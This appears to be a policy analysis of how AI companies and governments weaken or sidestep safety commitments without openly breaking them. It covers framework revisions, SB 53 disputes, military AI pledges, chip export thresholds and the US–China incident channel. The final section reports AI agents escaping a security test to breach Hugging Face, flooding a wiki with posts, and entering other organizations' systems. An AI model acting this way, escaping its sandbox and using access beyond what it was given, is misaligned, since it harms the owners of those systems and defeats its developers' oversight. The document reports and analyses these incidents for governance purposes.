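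The new wording also makes later breaches easier to deny. Suppose three developers all promise to consider slowing down if they are ahead. Two are behind, so they have no duty. The third has a duty only if it accepts that it is ahead, and since different tests rank models differently, it can usually find one on which it trails. Even if it admitted to being ahead, it would have promised only to "consider" a delay, so all three could keep their promises without slowing down.

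OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, promising to hold back any model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. The promise makes no exception for what competitors do, and rewriting their own policies did not release them from it. A critic could therefore argue that a policy clause tied to competitors defeats the purpose of the commitments, even though the company published the clause. The company could answer that the commitments let each signatory set its own thresholds and that it has only moved them. Nobody has the authority to settle the argument, which makes this a better example of sub-threshold defection than the withdrawal itself.

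### The MisAnthropic Statement

The February revision returned to the news on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

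The Center for AI Safety organized the statement and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarizes its three charges:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

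At least 80 people signed the petition, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI, also signed. Some signatories have interests of their own, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI. Exame points out that the signatories were criticizing the company's conduct and had not tested its models. It also reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert, himself a critic of Anthropic, found the text too strong.

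Only the second charge concerns a safety commitment that Anthropic dropped. The first is an accusation of hypocrisy, and there is some evidence for it. Mint reports that Anthropic, in its filing with the US securities regulator, described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. But the company had not promised not to do this, so it did not defect by the first of the four tests.

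The lobbying charge fails the same test, and the record is mixed. Anthropic proposed changes to California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but didn't formally endorse it. A year later, it publicly backed SB 53. Lobbying still matters for minor breaches because it can change how serious a breach must be to draw a response. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, says Anthropic shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Critics of AI developers now have their best chance of a ruling under state law.

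The word "quietly" does not suit the February revision, which Anthropic announced and defended in the press. It suits the ASL-4 promise much better.

Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment, but it had already answered similar criticism. In September, after a departing researcher accused it of gambling with people's lives, it said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company also said its scaling policy sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The new version of the policy does this only in a weaker, conditional sense.

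The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a list of complaints by Calvin with his own list of things Anthropic had done, including supporting SB 53, delaying the Mythos model, aggressively filtering out biological misuse and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a great deal by making these choices, but believes that circumstances forced several of them. Such sacrifices are evidence that a company takes safety seriously in general, but they don't show whether it kept a particular promise.

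### Choosing which document applies

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a disagreement about a framework's wording can now become a legal dispute. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has made two sets of accusations against OpenAI on this basis.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, because of this classification, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. It said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

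OpenAI denied breaking the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, sets out its defense, which has three steps:

1. The wording of the framework was "ambiguous".
2. Its intended meaning was that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.
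3. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, so the safeguards were unnecessary.

Each step of OpenAI's defense has a weakness. Calvin, who read the same documents, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI explained what it meant by the criteria in the system card it published with the model, just when the narrower reading became useful. The company also admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

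This doesn't prove bad faith, since people who draft complicated policies can leave gaps without noticing. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its own model met the condition. As the Midas Project argued, the company could have clarified the text before the release. That would have been an ordinary revision instead of a disputed reading.

The second set of accusations came in September. By then OpenAI had two documents, one of which was the Frontier Governance Framework it had published in May to meet the requirements of SB 53. In that framework, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers, which would determine the safeguards.

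Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then published no tiers for three releases in a row: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards had no sections for the four categories. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. On this view, the newer document in effect restates the older one for regulators, so a company that follows the older one also follows the newer one.

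The defense works only where the two documents match. According to the Midas Project, they do not match on loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk. Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* notes that OpenAI's documentation for Astra does cover people's ability to control the model and describes a system that monitors it for misaligned behavior in real time. But without a risk tier for loss of control, outsiders can't tell whether these safeguards are the ones OpenAI promised for a model with Astra's level of risk.

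OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. That would answer the charge that it never did the assessment, but not the charge that it failed to publish what SB 53 requires, which is a summary of the risk assessments that large developers make under their frameworks.

Of all the cases, this one most clearly meets the first test, because the commitment is recent, written and legally binding. It is harder to tell whether it meets the third. When Nolan asked about the February complaint, the California attorney general's office said it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project's analysis is an accusation by a campaigning group, and a regulator or court could read the documents differently.

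Anthropic also has two documents. Calvin complains that its separate "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than its scaling policy and has no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. A developer can then publicize its more ambitious policy while answering to the state only for the weaker one. OpenAI's position is odder, because the document it wrote for the state is the more demanding of the two on loss of control.

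California could reduce the room for such disputes by specifying how much detail frameworks should contain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists this among the choices the state still has to make in implementing the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI simply wants weak rules, though a developer may welcome a stricter law that also binds its competitors.

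A company that interprets its own rules also decides when its most serious pledges apply. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had pledged to pause development at "critical", the highest level of danger, until it had better controls. In July, after some of the company's models attacked another company's systems during a test, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that its models appeared to have reached that level. OpenAI labeled Astra critical in September and released it that month. By then it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this honored the pledge, because OpenAI decided when its models had become critical, what to stop, and which controls were good enough for it to resume.

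### Late reports and shorter tests

Three releases in 2025 drew complaints about missing safety documents.

| Model | Release | Safety document | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | A short model card about three weeks later, and a fuller one afterwards | Google called the first release experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | No system card; some test results on a web page in May | OpenAI said that it was not a frontier model |
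| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | A model card about six weeks later | An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google and OpenAI had signed the White House commitments of 2023, in which companies promised to publish reports on all significant new models within scope. The public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, but Google's report came three weeks later, too late to help them decide whether to trust it. Google had called the release experimental, which allowed it to say that the real launch was still to come. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments as well. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

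The dispute over GPT-4.1 depends on the word "current" in the 2023 commitments, which cover models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and give GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. If "current" means 2023, GPT-4.1 was covered, because it was better than GPT-4. If it means the day a model is released, GPT-4.1 was not covered, because OpenAI already had stronger models. Under the second reading, a company could release a series of models, each a little weaker than the best one on the market, without ever having to report on any of them. But under the first, developers would eventually have to write a full report on every cheap and unremarkable model. The second reading, which is OpenAI's, is reasonable enough that the case is weak as an accusation and useful mainly as an example of loose wording.

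xAI never signed the White House commitments. It did sign the Seoul ones, but these require openness about a company's framework and do not demand a report with every model. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI criticized the launch of Grok 4 anyway, which suggests that developers had come to expect such reports whether or not anyone had promised them. The adviser who defended xAI was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and later helped to lead the campaign against Anthropic.

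In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework and said it would finish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August. The breach was easy to verify from the dates, and it drew some criticism but no penalty.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models from months to days. OpenAI told the newspaper that automation had made its evaluations more efficient. Both statements may be true. Obsolete cites the newspaper's report as part of a wider pattern of cutting corners. The White House commitments require testing before release but set no minimum time, so a company can keep shortening its tests without clearly breaking its word. The number of days alone does not show whether the tests got worse, because a good automated test may find in a day what people needed weeks to find, while other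 problems appear only when people have time to explore.

The law on safety documents has changed more than the law on testing. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model, so the three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be much harder to defend. Providers that follow the safety chapter of the EU code must also send the Commission a report on each model it covers. The complaints of September 2026 reflect this change, since OpenAI had published a system card for Astra and its critics objected to what was missing from it.

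### What the compliance scores measure

Individual cases can be misleading because critics pay more attention to famous companies and to conduct that leaves public evidence. Two projects have tried to compare developers systematically.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It broke the eight pledges down into a detailed rubric and gave each company a percentage score based on public evidence that it had done what the rubric required. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and would let a thief copy it. The average for that pledge was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

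The scores are based on public disclosure, so they don't show that 11 companies left their models unprotected. A company that protected its models without disclosing it would score the same as one that did nothing.

Simple arithmetic shows how large the uncertainty is. Suppose that a company carries out a share *c* of what it promised, and discloses a share *d* of what it carried out. If everything it discloses is true, its score is

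*c* × *d*.

A company that scores 50% could be doing everything and disclosing half of it, or doing half and disclosing all of it. Since a company can't truthfully disclose work it hasn't done, *c* is at least as high as the score if the disclosures are true, and may be as high as 100%. If some of the disclosures are false, *c* may be lower than the score.

Outsiders have the most trouble judging compliance on security, where companies have a respectable reason to keep details secret, so a low score on weight security mostly reflects outsiders' lack of information. A low score on publishing reports, however, is real evidence of non-compliance, because a company that promised to publish and didn't has broken its promise. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies that make public commitments should also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

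The same ambiguity affects comparisons over time. If a score falls from one year to the next, the developer may have dropped a safeguard or merely stopped describing it. A developer could also raise its score by writing more about the same work, and would have an incentive to do so if it expected to be scored.

For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. The experts used public material and companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

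These grades reflect the experts' view of what a responsible developer should do, whether or not the company has promised to do it. A company that promised little could receive a D without breaking its word, or a B despite breaking a promise if its safeguards were excellent. The index is useful for comparing developers, but a poor grade is not evidence of defection. The questionnaire only partly solves the problem of silence, because companies can decline to answer and the panel cannot inspect their systems.

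### Have developers changed what "safety" means?

Both projects mostly accept the industry's vocabulary. If a company reports that it has "red-teamed" a model, a scorer can check that it did so but does not normally ask whether the term's meaning has changed. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that it has. They accuse AI developers and some safety organizations of "safety revisionism", or replacing the established terms and methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones that are easier to satisfy.

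Khlaaf and Myers West examine three terms, including *safety*. In fields such as nuclear power and aviation, the word means preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings in a particular use. They say that AI developers use it for "alignment", meaning whether a model follows human intentions, or for tests of what a model can do. A model could do well on both and still be too unreliable to use in a hospital or a weapon.

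A *safety case* is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Engineers need a target before writing one, because the argument has to show that the system meets it. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Google DeepMind reversed this order in its Frontier Safety Framework by basing a target on a safety case. A company that does this derives its standard from the same document that is supposed to show it has met the standard.

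*Red-teaming* in cybersecurity is a staged attack that tests whether an organization can detect an intruder and respond. In AI it has come to mean prompting a model to see whether it produces harmful output, then adjusting the safeguards. The AI version is cheaper and reveals less about how a company would cope with a real attack.

Khlaaf and Myers West also compare how precisely safety engineers and AI developers define their targets. Safety engineers use numerical levels that state how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. At the strictest level the limit is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and at the loosest between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The AI claims they criticize, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", include no probability and no definition of catastrophe. Nobody can show that a developer has missed such a target until the catastrophe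 happens.

This reflects a disagreement about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. He held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and public institutions should decide which to accept. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer both estimates the risks and decides which to accept.

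Khlaaf and Myers West's critique is limited because it mainly concerns military uses, where established standards already exist and a mistaken target can kill people. A general-purpose chatbot has no single use or defined environment, so its developer can't easily write a traditional safety case for it. They would answer that each application should therefore be assessed separately, which seems right for weapons and hospitals. But a model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon is dangerous across many applications, and it causes harm by working well, which methods for preventing equipment failure were not designed to address. Testing a model's capabilities is a sensible way to find out whether it can give such help.

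The charge does not amount to defection under the four tests either. Developers did not promise to use the nuclear industry's definitions, and the newer sense of "red-teaming" was already common in AI when companies signed the White House commitments in 2023. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, the promise was undemanding from the start, and readers who knew the older meaning overestimated it.

Khlaaf took a similar view of Anthropic's February 2026 revision. According to the AI Now Institute, where she is chief AI scientist, she said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" and that its policies had always focused on distant catastrophes and neglected present harms. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, objected because it thought the promise Anthropic dropped had been worth having.

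The White House Accord borrows "internal controls" and "independent audit" from accounting, where the terms have settled meanings. A board member with a background in finance may therefore read "the auditor found the controls effective" as a much stronger assurance than an auditor of AI can give.

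## How can states defect from AI norms without openly breaking them?

Few AI norms for states are precise enough for anyone to show that a state has broken one. A critic can compare an OpenAI release with OpenAI's own framework, but most government promises about military AI contain no dates, quantities or definitions. As a result, few defections by states have been documented. There is good evidence of how governments word their promises, guard their secrets and adopt autonomous weapons, but the claim that they will use these practices to get around AI norms is mostly extrapolated from their incentives and from related fields such as export controls.

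### What have states agreed to?

| Norm | Who accepted it | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | The United States and more than 50 other states, but not China or Russia | Lawful use, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, testing, and the ability to switch systems off |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
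| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states at the summit, but not the United States or China | Human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, testing and training |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | Warnings about serious AI incidents |
| Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | The treaty's parties | No specific rule on autonomous weapons yet |

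Only the CCW is legally binding. Its existing protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and the general laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons.

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague in 2023, where about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action. China did not endorse the text agreed in Seoul in 2024, and neither China nor the United States signed the one in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. According to Reuters, the Dutch defense minister said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. The drop in signatures is a loss of open support rather than defection, since a state that declines to sign has promised nothing. The later texts were also more detailed, which may have put some states off.

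The promise on nuclear weapons narrowed less visibly. The Political Declaration, as the United States first published it in February 2023, called for human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The version that other states endorsed that November left this out. Biden and Xi later affirmed human control over the decision itself. If a system reads radar data and recommends a launch within minutes, it informs the decision, so the February wording covers it. Under the Biden–Xi wording, a president who follows the recommendation can still say that a human made the decision.

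In the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, governments argued over whether to "negotiate" or "develop" an instrument. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, then proposed starting talks on a binding agreement at the treaty's review conference in November, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few objectors can block a text. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules and that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The conference settled on "develop", and a group of government experts now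 has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

Opposing a treaty in the open breaks no promise. It does give armies two more years to establish a practice before any rule exists.

### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and "guardrails" for AI were on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to The Next Web. Neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology (CSIS, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). But Beijing soon confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026).

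China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The trade setting could make small breaches easier to get away with. An official with a complaint about a missed warning would have to raise it with the people also negotiating tariffs, and might let it pass. This is speculation, because no such complaint has become public.

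The next round was due in November, on the 27th according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. Neither government seems to have announced since then that the meeting took place or what the two sides decided.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it from the same interview. In the first, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose and killed one soldier without anyone's approval would break the first version but probably not the second.

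China's account is vaguer still. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. It is therefore barely a commitment. China could answer an American accusation of a breach by saying that it had never accepted Bessent's wording, and the United States could rely on whichever of his sentences suited it.

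### How much human judgment is enough?

Bessent also hopes to exchange ideas with China on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Pentagon has long used a similar phrase in Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each target.

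An army could claim that it uses human judgment under any of these arrangements:

- A person finds each target and orders each strike.
- Software proposes targets and a person approves each one.
- A person approves an operation and software chooses the targets.
- A person switches on a weapon that attacks anything matching a description within a set area and time.

A state could move down this list over several years without changing its public position. Centrum.cz asks whether approving a whole operation would satisfy the Shenzhen understanding, or whether a commander would have to confirm each attack. Neither government has answered. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that they have not said which operations count as "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance.

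Flexible wording has a serious military justification. For decades, warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor could not approve each shot in time. A rule requiring human approval of each shot would ban these guns, which few people object to.

Even that strict rule would leave room for erosion, because it doesn't specify how carefully a person must look. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions must stay with humans. In one well-known allegation of this kind, Israeli intelligence officers quoted by *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 said that staff sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts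 must examine each target independently. None of the norms in the table sets a minimum review time, so even if the allegation is true, it is hard to say which AI commitment the practice would break.

### Who decides what a military contract allows?

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which already supplied its model Claude to the military, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon said that it had no interest in either, but that a supplier should not decide what the military may lawfully do. Anthropic refused the terms. In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged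 the label in court.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The agreement lets the military use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but bars it from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

Both companies could say that they had a limit on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's exception would have applied whatever the law said, but OpenAI's clause applies only where some other rule already requires human control. One of those rules is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which calls for appropriate human judgment but does not ban autonomous weapons, so the clause stays flexible as long as the directive does.

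OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed it, so a later change would not loosen the limit. It also said that it would provide its models only through the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This cloud-only restriction may be the more useful limit, since it doesn't depend on how lawyers interpret the word "requires".

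The Pentagon also had a reasonable point about democratic control, since elected governments, unlike private companies, answer for how a country fights. The dispute shows that two contracts can both appear to restrict autonomous weapons while permitting quite different things, but it is not evidence that anyone defected from an international norm.

### What happens when the limit is a number?

Governments could replace vague terms with exact figures. The best-documented example of how designers respond to an exact limit comes from American export controls, which restrict the chips that companies may sell to China. Nvidia designed several chips to fall just below the limits. This was lawful, and neither Nvidia nor China had agreed to the rule, which the United States imposed. The case therefore fails the first test for sub-threshold defection.

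The rules use a processing score, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The 2022 rule also counted how fast chips exchange data. The 2023 rule dropped that measure and added density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

| US rule | Restricted at or above | Standard chip | Chip for China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
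| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 and link speed of 600 GB/s | A100: 4,992 and 600 GB/s | A800: 4,992 and 400 GB/s |
| October 2022 | The same | H100: about 15,800 and 900 GB/s | H800: about 15,800 and 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | Score of 2,400 with density of 1.6, or score of 1,600 with density of 3.2 | H100: about 15,800, density about 19 | H20: 2,368, density about 2.9 |

The 2022 rule covered only chips that reached its thresholds for both processing power and link speed, so Nvidia kept the processing power and slowed the links between chips to make the H800. Developers train large models on thousands of connected chips, and slower links leave those chips idle some of the time. Even so, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

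The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368 (148 × 16), 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. It has only about 15% of the H100's processing power, so in this case the rule did deprive Chinese buyers of a lot of processing power. But its memory is faster than the H100's, which helps when running a finished model, and the 2023 rule did not count memory speed.

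In December 2023 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cutoff to enable AI in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the government did not require a license for the H20, or for any chip that matched its memory or link speeds, until April 2025, and it relented that summer.

In January 2026 it reversed the usual order and drew a limit around a chip that already existed. It agreed to consider licenses for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 GB/s. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s, fits easily. It was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under license in November, although Bessent told CNBC that Chinese orders were few. (American investigators are also looking into possible chip smuggling, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports.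 That is an allegation of lawbreaking and a separate matter.)

Washington could rewrite the limit because it had written the rule alone. If two states agreed on a limit for military AI and one built systems just below it, the other would need that state's consent to tighten the limit. This is extrapolation, but it suggests that an agreement with exact figures also needs a quick procedure for changing them.

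### Secrecy and intermediaries

A state can avoid arguing about what a rule means if nobody can see what it did. Several rules openly allow for this. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national-security purposes. The A Coruña declaration asks states to share information about their oversight "where consistent with national security". Many states also have a treaty duty to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but they don't have to publish the result.

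These exemptions are documented, but the idea that states use them to hide breaches of AI norms is mostly inference. It is hard to test because a state can say the details are secret whether it has a good weapon review or none. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

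A state can also leave the act to someone who made no promise. The Political Declaration covers the armed forces of the states that endorsed it, and contains much less about foreign contractors or allied militias. Libya is a partial example. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli, which Turkey supported, had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters. The panel said the weapon could attack without a data link to its operator, but did not establish that a drone had chosen a target by itself. The manufacturer said the Kargu-2 could not attack unless an operator pressed the button. No AI norm covered the case at the time. If one had, Turkey could have disputed who used the weapon, which mode it was in and whether the promise extended to its allies.

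States can also act through companies. In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, where they could rent computing power without importing hardware. These firms were getting around a rule imposed on them, and no public evidence shows that Beijing directed them. But a state that had accepted a limit on its own military computing could use the same method and say that a private company had rented the machines.

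### How can a weapon become autonomous without looking different?

Arms control has usually dealt with things that inspectors can count or measure, such as missiles, but an armed drone's autonomy depends largely on its software. An update can remove the step in which a person confirms the target without any change to the aircraft, camera or processor.

The war in Ukraine shows how practice moves toward that point. Early in the war, operators steered small attack drones by video all the way to the target. Both sides learned to jam the radio link, so manufacturers added software that follows a target the operator has marked and steers the last few hundred meters by itself. Kateryna Bondar, in the CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets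 from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

A gain that large can explain the change without any plan to weaken a norm. Jamming made the link between operator and drone unreliable, and the obvious solution was software that could finish the attack without it. Other software now helps operators find targets, and the next step is to let it attack them. *New Scientist* reported in October 2023, based on the developer's account, that Ukraine had already used Saker Scout drones on a small scale to attack without human oversight. Bondar, writing later, still described Ukrainian systems as partly autonomous, with people deciding whom to attack.

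The growth of autonomy in these weapons is documented, but the case for calling it defection is weak. No agreed norm set a limit for Ukraine or Russia, and a country under invasion has strong reasons to use what works. Still, this step-by-step growth resembles salami tactics, and it could make a future rule harder to verify. If states agree in 2028 to keep a human in control of each attack, an army that already has the hardware could comply in a demonstration, then change a setting in the field to remove that control. An outsider who examined the drone afterward might not be able to tell which setting it had used.

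### What if a government simply says nothing?

The US–China incident channel depends on each side telling the other about embarrassing incidents. When the channel launched, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would call for its use. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents were reportable or what should happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

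Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that got into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

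Suppose an American company's agent enters a Chinese ministry's server during a test, reads some files and damages nothing. This case is invented, but OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The United States should warn China under Triolo's threshold but need not under Chan's. An American official who kept quiet could later cite Chan's threshold, as could a Chinese official if the roles were reversed.

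The White House calls the technology "super intelligence," while China calls it AI. American officials use their term for AI in general, but a government looking for an excuse could say that an ordinary model isn't super intelligence and so the channel doesn't cover it.

A government may be tempted to stay silent because a warning reveals what its country's models can do and how poorly someone controlled them. It may also stay silent because it doesn't know about the incident. Triolo says both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and without that requirement a government may not find out. Unlike SB 53, the channel has no published deadline for reports, so a government that meant to give a warning could delay it until the other side had found the intrusion and begun to wonder whether it was an attack.

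## When an accident or an AI agent is blamed, how can error be told from intent?

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the victim sees much the same thing whether or not someone ordered the attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, found an intruder in its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that autonomous agents carried out from start to finish, but the company did not know whose model the agents used. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had escaped from a security test.

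The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. No public evidence suggests that any developer intended the breach or the similar incidents that came to light over the next few months. But a party that had broken a norm on purpose would also call it an accident, so the claim needs checking against evidence.

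### Four denials

A party accused of a breach can answer in four ways:

- It did not happen.
- It was not us.
- We did not mean it.
- It was not against the rule.

Accused parties often move down this list as evidence comes in. A developer that says an act was an accident has already admitted that the act happened and that its own agent did it.

A claim that a breach did not happen fails if someone else holds a record of it. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a moderator deleted many of the pages, but outside researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. Often there is no such record. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organizations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had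 not noticed.

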